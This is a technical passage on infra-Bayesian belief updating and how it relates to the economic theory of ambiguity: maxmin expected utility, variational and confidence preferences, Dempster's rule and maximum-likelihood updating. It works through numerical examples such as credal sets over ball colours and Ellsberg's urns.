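The more natural choice for g is what the agent's own plan would have earned outside Z. f and f′ have the same ranking after the update as f★g and f′★g had before it, because normalising only shifts and rescales the values. With this g, the update therefore preserves the ranking that the agent used when it planned. Gilboa and Schmeidler had connected this property with worst-case updating in 1993.

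### Uncertain evidence

Many observations make some states more likely without excluding any. To handle them, Kosoy and Appel replace the event with a likelihood function L, where L(s) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent would make the observation in state s. The combined payoff becomes

(f★g)(s) = L(s)f(s) + (1 − L(s))g(s),

and the formula for the update stays the same. An event is the special case in which L is 1 inside Z and 0 outside it.

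The derivation adds to each state whether the agent makes the observation. Making the observation is then an ordinary event, and g(s) is the payoff in state s if the agent does not make it. Kosoy and Appel also had a technical reason for the extension. On infinite spaces, their h applies only to continuous payoffs, and a bet on an event is discontinuous unless the event is both open and closed. Events defined by a finite record of discrete observations meet this condition, but many others do not. Using a continuous likelihood function avoids the discontinuity.

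For a single distribution, the off-event payoff cancels as before. K is now the expectation of (1 − L)g, and subtracting it leaves E_p(Lf)/E_p(L). Each state's new probability is its old probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all states, which is the usual form of Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a witness glimpses the ball in poor light and says "red" with probability 0.9 if the ball is red and 0.1 if it is any other colour. A believer in P1 who hears "red" raises the probability of red from 0.1 to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, whatever g is. An agent with the credal set C values a bet on red at 0.5 when g = 0 and at about 0.84 when g = 1.

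### Weighted hypotheses

Bayes' rule also has a role one level up, where it shifts weight between hypotheses. Suppose that the agent has hypotheses h_1, h_2 and so on, with prior weights w_i, so that its overall belief is h = Σ w_i h_i. Each hypothesis may be any infradistribution. Let P_i be the denominator P_g(Z) that belongs to h_i. Rearranging the update formula for h_i gives

h_i(f★g) − h_i(0★g) = P_i × (h_i|Z,g)(f).

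The numerator of the update for h is the weighted sum of these differences, and its denominator is the weighted sum of the P_i. It follows that

(h|Z,g)(f) = Σ w_i P_i (h_i|Z,g)(f) / Σ w_i P_i.

Kosoy and Appel call this theorem InfraBayes. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and changes its weight from w_i to w_i P_i / Σ w_j P_j. Bayes' rule has the same form but replaces P_i with the probability of the observation under hypothesis i.

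If every hypothesis is a single distribution, P_i is exactly that probability, because K cancels from it. Equal weights on P1 and P2 therefore become 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability of red becomes 7/12 for any g. A Bayesian who conditions the average of P1 and P2 gets the same result. Aryal and colleagues used this reduction to check both the theory and their program.

The agent with the credal set C considers the same two distributions without weights, and it values the bet on red at 0.625 when g = 1. This value can exceed 7/12, even though the rule assumes the worst case, because it is not a lower bound on the probability of red. Before normalisation, the bet is worth 0.7 in the worst case, including what a green ball would have paid. The agent subtracts 0.2, the worst-case value if the bet paid nothing in Z, and divides by 0.8.

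For hypotheses that are themselves credal sets, P_i also depends on g. If every state outside Z pays the same amount c, then

P_g(Z) = (1 − c) × (lowest probability of Z) + c × (highest probability of Z),

where the lowest and highest are over the members of the set. For C and "not green", this is 0.4 + 0.4c. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of P_g(Z) as how much the agent has at stake inside Z, given what happens outside, and reserving the word "probability" for the case g = 0.

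The choice of g can therefore change which hypothesis an observation favours. Let U be the distribution that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so that "not green" has a probability of 2/3 under U. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on C and U and observes "not green". With g = 0, the weight on C falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 2/3) = 3/8. With g = 1, it rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 2/3) = 6/11. The theorem has the form of Bayes' rule in both cases, but only a hypothesis with one minimal point is guaranteed to be reweighted by the evidence alone.

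An agent could avoid revising the weights by skipping normalisation. Each hypothesis's raw update is already scaled by its factor P_i, so the agent can still rank every payoff correctly using the original weights w_i. Normalising each hypothesis separately removes those factors, and the revised weights restore them.

The same care is needed when a belief depends on the agent's policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues an agent from the desert only after predicting that the agent will pay once in town. Suppose an agent that would pay survives with probability 0.99, and one that would not survives with probability 0.01. Survival is worth 0.4 after paying and 0.5 without paying, and death is worth 0. On finding itself alive, the agent makes a raw update with g = 0, under which paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If it normalised the belief for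 each policy separately, the values would be 0.4 and 0.5, and it would refuse. Each policy here has a single distribution, so separate normalisation is ordinary conditioning. To keep paying ranked above refusing, the agent must apply the same shift and scale to both policies.

### Successive observations

A Bayesian who learns Y and then Z ends up with the same beliefs as one who learns "Y and Z" at once. The infra-Bayesian update has this property if g stays the same. Suppose the agent updates on Y with off-event payoff g, and then on Z with off-event payoff g′. The second update extends f with g′ to all of Y, and the first extends the result with g to every state. Normalising between the updates makes no difference, because the final formula removes any shift or rescaling. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two steps equal one update on "Y and Z" whose off-event payoff is g outside Y and g′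 in the part of Y outside Z. If g′ = g, this combined payoff is g. For uncertain evidence, the likelihood functions multiply.

For example, an agent with the credal set C learns that the ball is not green and hears the witness say "red". With g = 0 throughout, a bet on red is worth 0.75 whichever observation the agent updates on first.

The order of updates can matter if their off-event payoffs differ. Suppose the agent uses an off-event payoff of 0 when it learns "not green" and 1 when it hears the witness. The bet on red is then worth 0.8125 if "not green" comes first and about 0.94 if the witness comes first. The values differ because a green ball always pays 0 in the first case, while in the second it pays 1 whenever the witness would not have said "red", which has probability 0.9.

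### When the denominator is zero

The update fails when h(1★g) = h(0★g), because normalising would mean dividing by zero. For a single distribution the denominator is p(Z), so this happens exactly when the observed event has probability zero.

The update can fail for a credal set even when some of its members give the event a positive probability. One example is the set of all mixtures of P2, which gives "not green" a probability of 0.8, and a distribution that makes green certain. The lowest probability of "not green" in this set is 0, so the denominator is 0 when g = 0. If the off-event payoff g is any fixed value above 0, the denominator also depends on the highest probability, 0.8, and the update works.

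With g = 1, the update effectively discards the refuted distribution, as a Bayesian would. That distribution, which made green certain, becomes a pair with zero measure and a constant of 1. This pair gives every payoff a value of 1, so it never lowers the worst case. P2 becomes (0.75, 0.25) with a constant of 0, which is P2 conditioned on "not green", and it alone determines the agent's values.

If the update fails for one of several weighted hypotheses, that hypothesis has a P_i of 0 and loses all its weight. The agent then relies on the hypotheses under which its choices still matter. Kosoy and Appel take this as a reason for a broad prior, since the whole update fails only if every hypothesis with positive weight has a denominator of zero.

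## Maxmin expected utility and the wider class of preferences that infra-Bayesianism allows

Kosoy and Appel start from a belief and derive an agent's choices from it, whereas the economists who studied maxmin expected utility started from choices and asked what beliefs could explain them. With the economists' axioms, one can tell from an agent's choices alone whether its belief is a single distribution, a credal set or something more general.

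### Ellsberg's two urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), the working paper that became their 1989 article, begins with another of Ellsberg's thought experiments. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the subject does not know how many there are of each. The subject can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, and wins $100 if the bet is correct. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) reports that the vast majority of people do not mind which colour they bet on within an urn, but that many would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

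Suppose that winning the $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. An expected-utility agent that is indifferent between the colours in urn B must give each a probability of ½, so it values bets on the two urns the same. If an agent instead has a credal set in which the probability of black in urn B ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour has a lower expectation of 0.5 in urn A and 0.4 in urn B, which gives the agent the preferences that Ellsberg described.

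Gilboa and Marinacci mention an argument that makes many theorists doubt the puzzle. A subject could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, and would then win with probability ½ whatever the urn contains. The maxmin agent accepts this calculation and values the coin-toss bet at 0.5, although it values a bet on either colour at only 0.4. Under expected utility, mixing two equally good bets can never produce a better one.

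### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler describe such mixtures in a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. An act assigns a lottery to each state, and a lottery is a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes. The agent knows the probabilities within each lottery but may not know the probabilities of the states. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. An equal mixture of the bets on red and black in urn B therefore gives a ½ chance of $100 in every state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

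The theorem has six axioms:

- **Weak order:** the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Certainty independence:** the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse than g.
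- **Monotonicity:** if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it considers any mixture of the two at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Four of these are standard. The usual independence axiom is stronger than certainty independence because it allows mixtures with any act, including acts that are not constant. An agent with the credal set C from the ball example violates it:

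| Act | Under P1 | Under P2 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on red | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Half blue, half green | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half red, half green | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The agent prefers blue to red, but after mixing each with a bet on green, it prefers the mixture that contains red. Bets on red and green do badly under different distributions, so they hedge each other, but bets on blue and green both do worst under P2. A constant act cannot hedge anything because it is worth the same under every distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler also defend their weaker axiom by arguing that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences when the act is constant.

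### From choices to a credal set

By Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem, preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, for some utility function u. The utility function is unique up to the choice of its zero and unit. The set is unique if the sixth axiom also holds. If it fails, u is constant and any such set fits.

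The proof starts with constant acts. For these, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function u. By continuity and monotonicity, every act f is exactly as good as some constant act, and the value of f is defined as that act's utility. This gives a function I that assigns a number to every payoff, where a payoff is a list of utilities, one for each state.

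Certainty independence restricts I. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a payoff f and a sure payoff v. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 must leave it indifferent, so half of f is worth half of v. Mixing them with other sure payoffs shows in the same way that adding a constant to f adds that constant to its value. Together these facts give

I(c + af) = c + a I(f) for any a ≥ 0,

which is the equation that defines a crisp infradistribution. Monotonicity of the preferences makes I monotone, and uncertainty aversion makes it concave.

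The last step recovers the set of distributions from I. For each payoff f, a separation theorem from convex analysis gives a distribution whose expected value for f equals I(f) and whose expected value for every other payoff is at least I of that payoff. These distributions, together with their mixtures and limits, form a set whose lower expectation is I. No other closed, convex set has the same lower expectation, because if two such sets differ, one contains a distribution outside the other, and some payoff has a lower worst-case expected value under the first set than under the second.

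With finitely many states, crisp infradistributions therefore correspond exactly to maxmin preferences. Restricting payoffs to between 0 and 1 has no effect here, since the equation lets one shrink and shift any bounded payoff into that range and convert its value back. With infinitely many states, the theories differ in technical details. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow distributions that are only finitely additive, while Kosoy and Appel use continuous payoffs and ordinary, countably additive measures.

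Schmeidler had earlier axiomatised a similar rule that starts from a number v(E) for each event, where the numbers need not add up as probabilities do. The rule orders an act's payoffs from lowest to highest, multiplies each increase by v of the event that the payoff reaches at least the higher level, and adds the results (a Choquet integral). Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that taking v(E) to be the lowest probability of E in a credal set can lose information. With C, for example, a payoff of 1 on blue, ½ on red and 0 on green has an expected value of 0.35 under P1 and 0.5 under P2, so the maxmin agent values it at 0.35. The lowest probability of "red or blue" is 0.4 and that of blue is 0.2, so Schmeidler's earlier rule gives ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3. The lower value comes from distributions such as (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which give every event at least its lowest probability in C but are not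 in C themselves.

### Full independence leaves one distribution

Suppose the agent satisfies the usual independence axiom and is indifferent between f and g. Mixing each of them half and half with g must leave it indifferent, so half f and half g is exactly as good as g. Hedging then never gains anything. The same holds for acts of unequal value, because adding a constant to the worse one makes them equal. It follows that

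I(½f + ½g) = ½I(f) + ½I(g)

for all payoffs f and g.

This applies to a bet on an event E and a bet against it, each paying 1 if it wins. Holding half of each bet pays ½ for certain, so the values of the two bets must add up to 1. Under a credal set, the bet on E is worth the lowest probability of E, and the bet against E is worth 1 minus the highest. These add up to 1 only if the lowest and highest probabilities are equal. Since this holds for every event, all the distributions in the set give each event the same probability. The set therefore has only one member, and I is expected utility under that distribution.

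C fails the test. A bet on green is worth 0.2 and a bet against green is worth 0.4, so their sum falls short of 1 by 0.4, which is the width of the range for green, from 0.2 to 0.6. In urn B, the bets on red and black are each worth 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.2 is again the width of the range.

### Weaker axioms and wider classes

An infra-Bayesian belief can also contain scales and constants, which certainty independence rules out. Economists have separately studied preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion but only a weaker form of certainty independence.

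Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise agents that value an act at the minimum of

E_p(u(f)) + c(p)

over all distributions p. The function c is an index of the agent's attitude to ambiguity. A distribution with a large c(p) sets the value only if the act does much worse under it than under the others. In infra-Bayesian terms, (p, c(p)) is an a-measure with a scale of 1 and a constant of c(p), so these variational preferences match the translation-invariant class. The smallest value of c is 0, which corresponds to the condition h(0) = 0.

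For example, under the translation-invariant belief with corners (P1, 0) and (P2, 0.4), a bet against red is worth 0.8, so the agent is indifferent between this bet and a sure 0.8. If we mix each half and half with a sure 0, the mixture with the bet is worth 0.45 and the other is worth 0.4. The agent is no longer indifferent, which violates certainty independence. If we mix them with a sure 1 instead, the values are 0.95 and 0.9, so the mixture with the bet is still worth 0.05 more. Variational preferences satisfy only a weaker form of the axiom, which says that replacing the sure payoff in both mixtures with another, at the same weight, does not change their ranking.

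The variational class includes the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which Maccheroni and colleagues describe as widely used in macroeconomics and finance. These preferences use one reference distribution and set c(p) to a positive number θ times the relative entropy of p, which measures how far p departs from the reference. With P1 as the reference and θ = ½, a bet on blue is worth about 0.15, half its expected value under P1. This value is the sum of the worst-case probability of blue, which is about 0.055 rather than 0.3, and the constant for that worst-case distribution, which is about 0.095. Such an agent favours one distribution and discounts the others gradually, so no credal set describes its belief.

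If payoffs are restricted to the range from 0 to 1, large values of c cannot be determined from an agent's choices. No payoff in that range has an expected value more than 0.5 higher under P1 than under P2, so adding (P2, 0.5) or (P2, 0.7) to (P1, 0) never changes the worst case, and an observer could not tell which of the two the agent had. Larger payoffs can distinguish them. For example, a bet paying 2 unless the ball is red is worth 1.3 with (P2, 0.5) and 1.5 with (P2, 0.7). Upper completion fixes the constant by convention. The completed set contains every pair that never changes a worst case, and the smallest such constant for P2 is 0.5.

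Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, use a multiplier where Maccheroni and colleagues add a constant. Their agent has a confidence φ(p) in each distribution, between 0 and 1, and considers only those above a positive threshold. It values an act at the minimum of

E_p(u(f)) / φ(p)

over those distributions. Dividing by a low confidence raises the value, so the agent gives less weight to distributions in which it has little confidence. These preferences match the homogeneous class, with a scale of λ = 1/φ(p) and a constant of 0. The highest confidence is 1, which gives h(1) = 1, and the threshold keeps the scales bounded.

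The homogeneous belief with corners (P1, 0) and (2P2, 0) thus describes an agent with full confidence in P1 and a confidence of ½ in P2. This agent also values a bet against red at 0.8, so it is indifferent between the bet and a sure 0.8. It stays indifferent if each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, since both mixtures are worth 0.4. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 1 instead, the agent prefers the mixture containing the bet, which is worth 0.95, to the other, which is worth 0.9. Only mixing with the worst payoff, 0, always preserves the agent's ranking.

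This match depends on payoffs having a lower limit. Chateauneuf and Faro consider acts that are bounded below, with the worst outcome at 0. The later version of infra-Bayesianism also allows negative payoffs. Under the same belief, a sure loss of 0.1 then has a value of −0.2, because doubling a loss makes it worse, so a low confidence would make a distribution more influential. The match therefore holds for payoffs from 0 to 1 but not for every payoff in the later version.

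These differences affect how much an agent bets. Suppose it has ½ and can stake any part of it at even odds against red. Under C, each unit staked lowers the worst-case value by 0.2, so the agent stakes nothing. Any maxmin agent's value changes at a constant rate with the size of a single bet, so it does best by staking either nothing or as much as it can. The variational agent above stakes 0.4 and the confidence agent stakes 5/12 (about 0.42), because those are the points at which P2 becomes their worst case.

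### The general case is only an approximate match

In 2011, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors characterised uncertainty-averse preferences, which contain all the preceding classes. These preferences must satisfy uncertainty aversion, monotonicity and continuity, but independence only among constant acts. The agent values an act f at the minimum over p of G(E_p(u(f)), p), where G may depend on p in any way that meets certain regularity conditions. An infradistribution has the same form, where G(t, p) is the lowest value of λt + b over all its a-measures (λp, b) for that p.

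| Infradistributions | Preferences | Mixtures that always keep the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal point | Expected utility | With any act |
| Crisp | Maxmin expected utility | With any sure payoff |
| Translation-invariant | Variational | With one sure payoff if they do so with another at the same weight |
| Homogeneous | Confidence | With the worst payoff |
| General | Uncertainty-averse, with exceptions | Only mixtures among constant acts |

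One exception is an infradistribution under which increasing a sure payoff eventually adds no value. Its corners are (3P1, 0) and (0, 1), the second of which has zero measure, and they give a payoff with expectation x under P1 the smaller of the values 3x and 1. This belief is normalised, but the agent is indifferent between a sure ⅓ and a sure 1. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 0, the agent prefers the mixture with 1, because a sure ½ is worth 1 and a sure 1/6 is worth only ½. This violates independence among constant acts. Obtaining uncertainty-averse preferences requires the further condition that h strictly increases with a sure payoff.

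The correspondence also fails in the other direction. Consider an agent that bets on a coin and, for any act it values at t, uses a probability of heads of 0.4 + 0.2t. An act that pays x on heads and y on tails then has the value

t = (0.4x + 0.6y) / (1 − 0.2(x − y)).

Bets on heads and on tails are both worth ½. The agent judges acts of equal value by the same probability, so a mixture of them also has that value. Uncertainty aversion therefore holds, as do the other axioms for uncertainty-averse preferences. If we plot acts by their payoffs x and y, acts of equal value lie on straight lines whose slope changes with t. No infradistribution produces this ranking, because its h would have to be concave. A concave function that is constant along straight lines rises at the same rate from every point of a line, so neighbouring lines would have to be parallel.

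A ranking can also fail to determine h. The earlier belief with corners (3P1, 0) and (¼P1, ¾) gives the same ranking of acts as expected utility under P1, so the preferences satisfy full independence even though the belief has more than one minimal point. In the crisp, translation-invariant and homogeneous classes, the ranking does determine h, because a sure payoff c always has value c, at least for c between 0 and 1.

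### Why an observation takes an agent out of the maxmin class

An infra-Bayesian agent with a credal set has maxmin preferences before it observes anything, but usually not after an update. Maxmin preferences satisfy certainty independence, which concerns mixing a sure payoff into an act in every state. After observing Z, the agent compares payoffs inside Z while the off-event payoff g stays fixed. Mixing in a sure payoff only inside Z can therefore hedge against g's payoffs outside Z.

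If g is the same number in every state outside Z, mixing acts on Z with that number preserves their ranking, because the result equals a mixture of the whole act with a constant. The updated belief is homogeneous when g = 0 and cohomogeneous when g = 1. When g = ½, the update of C on "not green" belongs to none of the named classes.

For C with g = 0, the updated agent is indifferent between the bet on blue and a sure 0.5. Mixing each half and half with a sure 1 makes the bet worth 0.875 and the sure payoff worth 0.75, so the agent violates certainty independence after the observation, although it satisfied it before the draw.

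In Chateauneuf and Faro's terms, this agent now has a confidence of 1 in P1 conditioned on "not green" and ½ in P2 conditioned on "not green", even though P2 gave the observation twice the probability that P1 did. Their formula describes the updated choices correctly, but φ here does not measure how well the evidence supports each distribution.

### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

The usual objection to maxmin expected utility is that it ignores every distribution except the worst one for the act being evaluated. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker, John, who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five websites and gets 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. Suppose his credal set runs from 25% to 53%, staying healthy without insurance is worth 1, falling ill without it is worth 0, and full insurance guarantees 0.5. (These utilities are not in their survey.) Going without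 insurance has a lower expectation of 0.47, so he insures. If he used the average of the five estimates, 36%, going without would be worth 0.64 and he would decline insurance. Under maxmin, he would still insure if the three lowest estimates were all zero, since only the 53% affects his choice.

Defenders reply that the set need not contain every conceivable distribution. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the agent's choices determine the set, and the axioms don't require it to be large. A subject who knows nothing about urn B can still have a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. If the range were 0 to 1, the subject would value a bet on either colour at nothing and give it up for any sure gain. Likewise, if John trusts only the three lower estimates, going without insurance is worth at least 0.73, and he declines to insure.

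This reply works best when the set describes the agent's attitude. Gilboa and Schmeidler also read the set as the possible distributions in a statistical problem, which makes their rule Wald's minimax criterion. An agent that reads its set this way cannot narrow it merely to avoid a pessimistic choice. The same limit applies to an agent relying on the guarantee behind a crisp infradistribution, because that guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in the set. If John narrows his range to 25–27% and his risk is really 53%, going without insurance has an expected value of 0.47, below the 0.73 he counted on.

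One of Gilboa and Marinacci's objections to Bayesianism is that Savage's axioms may persuade people that they should have a probability but do not specify which one. The maxmin axioms also leave open which set of probabilities to adopt, so John needs a reason to exclude the 53% estimate from his set, just as a Bayesian needs a reason to settle on 36%.

The wider classes partly answer the objection without excluding any estimate. If John attaches a constant of 0.1 to the two high estimates and 0 to the others, going without insurance is worth 0.57 under the 53% estimate. This is still the lowest value, but it is above 0.5, so he declines insurance. If insurance guaranteed 0.6, the high estimates would still determine his choice. The constants also need their own justification, and an act's value still depends only on the pair that gives the lowest total.

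*Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) proposes a test of rationality that could apply to any of these agents. A decision is rational for a person if they would not regret it after seeing an analysis they could have done at the time. By this test, John's caution is rational if he would not regret it after seeing that four of the five estimates made no difference. Gilboa accepts that the answer may vary between people and with the stakes, so we cannot tell from the axioms alone whether worst-case choice is too pessimistic.

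## Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 update rules and the infra-Bayesian update

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem describes how an agent chooses before it has learned anything, but not how it should respond to an observation. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed several rules for this in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). In one family of rules, the agent first fixes the payoff it would have received if the observed event had not happened. Each rule in this family ranks acts in the same order as the infra-Bayesian update that uses the same payoff.

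### Completing acts outside the event

The idea comes from Savage. To compare acts f and f′ after learning that Z happened, an agent can replace the outcomes of both acts outside Z with those of any third act, then check which of the two resulting acts it preferred before the observation. Under the sure-thing principle, the answer is the same for every third act. If the agent violates the principle, the answer can depend on the third act, so the agent has to choose one.

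Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains how Gilboa and Schmeidler built on this. They require only two things of an update rule. An agent that learns nothing must keep its preferences, and an agent that learns Z must base its preferences only on outcomes in Z. The second requirement is consequentialism. Gilboa and Schmeidler then consider the rules that complete every act with the same act outside Z. If g gives the payoffs of that act, then

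f is at least as good as f′ after Z exactly when f★g was at least as good as f′★g before.

(They call this the h-Bayesian update rule, because their letter for the fixed act is h.)

The infra-Bayesian update with the same g produces this ranking, because it only shifts and rescales the values h(f★g), where h is again the lower expectation. The two rules differ only when the update's denominator, P_g(Z), is zero. In that case, every completed act had the same value before the observation, so the 1993 rule makes the agent indifferent between all acts, while the infra-Bayesian update is undefined.

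In the ball example, the bets on blue and red have lower expectations of 0.2 and 0.1 under C when completed with 0 for green. When completed with 1 for green, they become bets on "blue or green" and "red or green", with lower expectations of 0.4 and 0.7. The agent therefore prefers blue after "not green" when g = 0 and red when g = 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler stated these rules for agents that follow Schmeidler's earlier theory, in which a number v(E) replaces the probability of each event E and the agent values acts by the Choquet integral. That theory allows agents that dislike hedging, and no infradistribution can describe such agents. It excludes the agent with the credal set C, because Schmeidler's rule undervalues some payoffs that this agent can accept. But the construction uses only the agent's ranking of acts, so it applies to both kinds of agent.

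### The worst and the best off-event payoff

When g = 0 or g = 1, the rule gives formulas that statisticians already knew. Let low(A) and high(A) be the lowest and highest probabilities of an event A in the credal set, so low(A) = 1 − high(not A). Suppose A is a subset of Z.

If g = 0, the completed bet on A pays 1 on A and 0 everywhere else, so it is worth low(A). A payoff of 1 throughout Z is worth low(Z), and a payoff of 0 is worth nothing. The updated value of the bet is therefore

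low(A) / low(Z).

For C and "not green", this is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for red and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for blue.

If g = 1, the completed bet loses only in the part of Z outside A, so it is worth 1 − high(Z without A). A payoff of 0 throughout Z is worth 1 − high(Z), and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. The updated value is

1 − high(Z without A) / high(Z).

This is Dempster's rule, which Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer later made part of his theory of belief functions. It gives 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625 for red and 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 for blue.

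Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, check that both formulas become ordinary conditional probability when the numbers v(E) add up as probabilities do. The third rule they consider, which corresponds to full Bayesian updating, also reduces to conditional probability in this case. The three rules still give different results for C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argued that the rule with g = 1 suits an uncertainty-averse agent because the rule is pessimistic. Pires explains that the agent assumes the best possible outcome would have followed if Z had not happened, so the rule reflects disappointment at learning Z. Eichberger and colleagues call the rule with g = 0 "optimistic".

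These labels describe the imagined alternative and don't reliably indicate how cautious the agent will be after updating. A Bayesian's values for the bets on red and blue would add up to 1 after "not green". For C they add up to 0.75 with g = 0 and 0.875 with g = 1, so the shortfall is smaller under the "pessimistic" rule.

The opposite happens to an agent that mostly trusts P1. Suppose its credal set contains every distribution 0.9P1 + 0.1q, where q is any distribution. With g = 0, the worst q always puts all its weight on green, where the payoff is 0. The agent then values bets by P1 conditioned on "not green", which gives 0.25 for red and 0.75 for blue, so one observation has turned an infinite credal set into a Bayesian belief. With g = 1, the bets are worth about 0.20 and 0.59. Together they fall short of 1 by 0.22, more than twice the shortfall of 0.1 for bets on the three colours before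 the draw.

Eichberger and colleagues derive both results for a wider class of beliefs, in which the agent may also give some weight to the best outcome. They object that the "optimistic" rule makes such an agent fully optimistic and Dempster's rule makes it fully pessimistic, whatever its attitude was before. This objection is weak against infra-Bayesianism because a worst-case agent is already fully pessimistic. When g = 0 removes all its doubt about P1, its attitude to uncertainty also no longer affects its choices.

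### The maximum-likelihood rule

The 1993 paper also defines update rules directly for sets of distributions. Under its maximum-likelihood rule, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions each of them on that observation. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that this rule could give classical statistics a nearly Bayesian foundation.

In C, P2 gives "not green" the highest probability, so the maximum-likelihood rule keeps only P2, which then gives red a probability of 0.75 and blue 0.25. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 also assigns 0.25 to the bet on blue, but it assigns 0.625 to the bet on red. The completed bet on red loses only if the ball is blue, so its worst case is P1, which the maximum-likelihood rule has discarded.

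According to Gilboa and Schmeidler, the two approaches coincide for agents that both the Choquet theory and the theory of multiple priors can describe. To make the agent with C one of these, we have to enlarge C to include every distribution that gives each event at least its lowest probability in C. The larger set, D, consists of all distributions in which red has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, blue between 0.2 and 0.3, and green between 0.2 and 0.6. It has four corners, two of which are P1 and P2. The last two columns below show what each corner becomes after updating on "not green", written as the measure on red and blue followed by the constant.

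| Corner of D (red, blue, green) | Probability of "not green" | After updating with g = 0 | After updating with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.4 | (0.25, 0.75), 0 | (0.125, 0.375), 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5), 0 | (0.25, 0.25), 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | (1.25, 0.75), 0 | (0.625, 0.375), 0 |
| P2 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | (1.5, 0.5), 0 | (0.75, 0.25), 0 |

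With g = 1, the first two corners no longer matter. P1, for example, gives a payoff f the value 0.125f(red) + 0.375f(blue) + 0.5, which is never below the third corner's 0.625f(red) + 0.375f(blue) because f(red) is at most 1. The remaining two corners are the ones that gave the observation the highest probability, and the update just conditions them on it. Both rules now give the bet on red a value of 0.625 and the bet on blue a value of 0.25.

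With g = 0, the update drops the last two corners instead. The agent conditions only the distributions that made the observation least probable, so on D this update is a minimum-likelihood rule. This is an extreme case of the behavior that led Kosoy and Appel to prefer g = 1 for an agent that doesn't care about the states it has ruled out. Both updates of D give a crisp belief, whereas the same updates of C leave rescaled measures or constants that no credal set can replace.

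In general, two conditions ensure that the maximum-likelihood rule and Dempster's rule agree. The credal set must contain every distribution compatible with its lower probabilities, and these must satisfy

low(A or B) + low(A and B) ≥ low(A) + low(B)

for all events A and B. (Lower probabilities over three states always satisfy this inequality, but with four or more they may not.) If g = 1, the states outside Z have the best payoff. Under the two conditions, every completed act then has a worst case that gives those states as little probability as possible, and so gives Z as much as possible. Discarding all the other distributions therefore never changes a worst case.

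Enlarging the set lowers the value of some payoffs before any observation, as Schmeidler's earlier rule did. According to Kovach's *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2015), the 1993 axioms for maximum-likelihood updating apply when lower probabilities of this kind determine the set, but don't extend to maxmin preferences in general. For a set like C, the maximum-likelihood rule and the update with g = 1 are still different rules.

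### An observation that one expert nearly predicted

Kovach thinks the maximum-likelihood rule responds too strongly to an observation. In his example, Kate consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay flat or shrink. Her credal set consists of all mixtures of their distributions. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The last column below shows the result of updating her credal set with g = 1, listing the measures of "flat" and "shrink" and then the constant.

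| Expert | Grow, flat, shrink | Probability of no growth | After updating with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12, 4/12, 1/12 | 5/12 | (4/11, 1/11), 6/11 |
| Second | 2/12, 8/12, 2/12 | 10/12 | (8/11, 2/11), 1/11 |
| Third | 1/12, 4/12, 7/12 | 11/12 | (4/11, 7/11), 0 |

Under the maximum-likelihood rule, Kate keeps only the third expert's distribution, although the second expert's gave the observation nearly as high a probability. Kovach proposes that she keep every distribution that gave the observation at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability. If that fraction is one half, she drops the first expert's distribution and keeps the other two.

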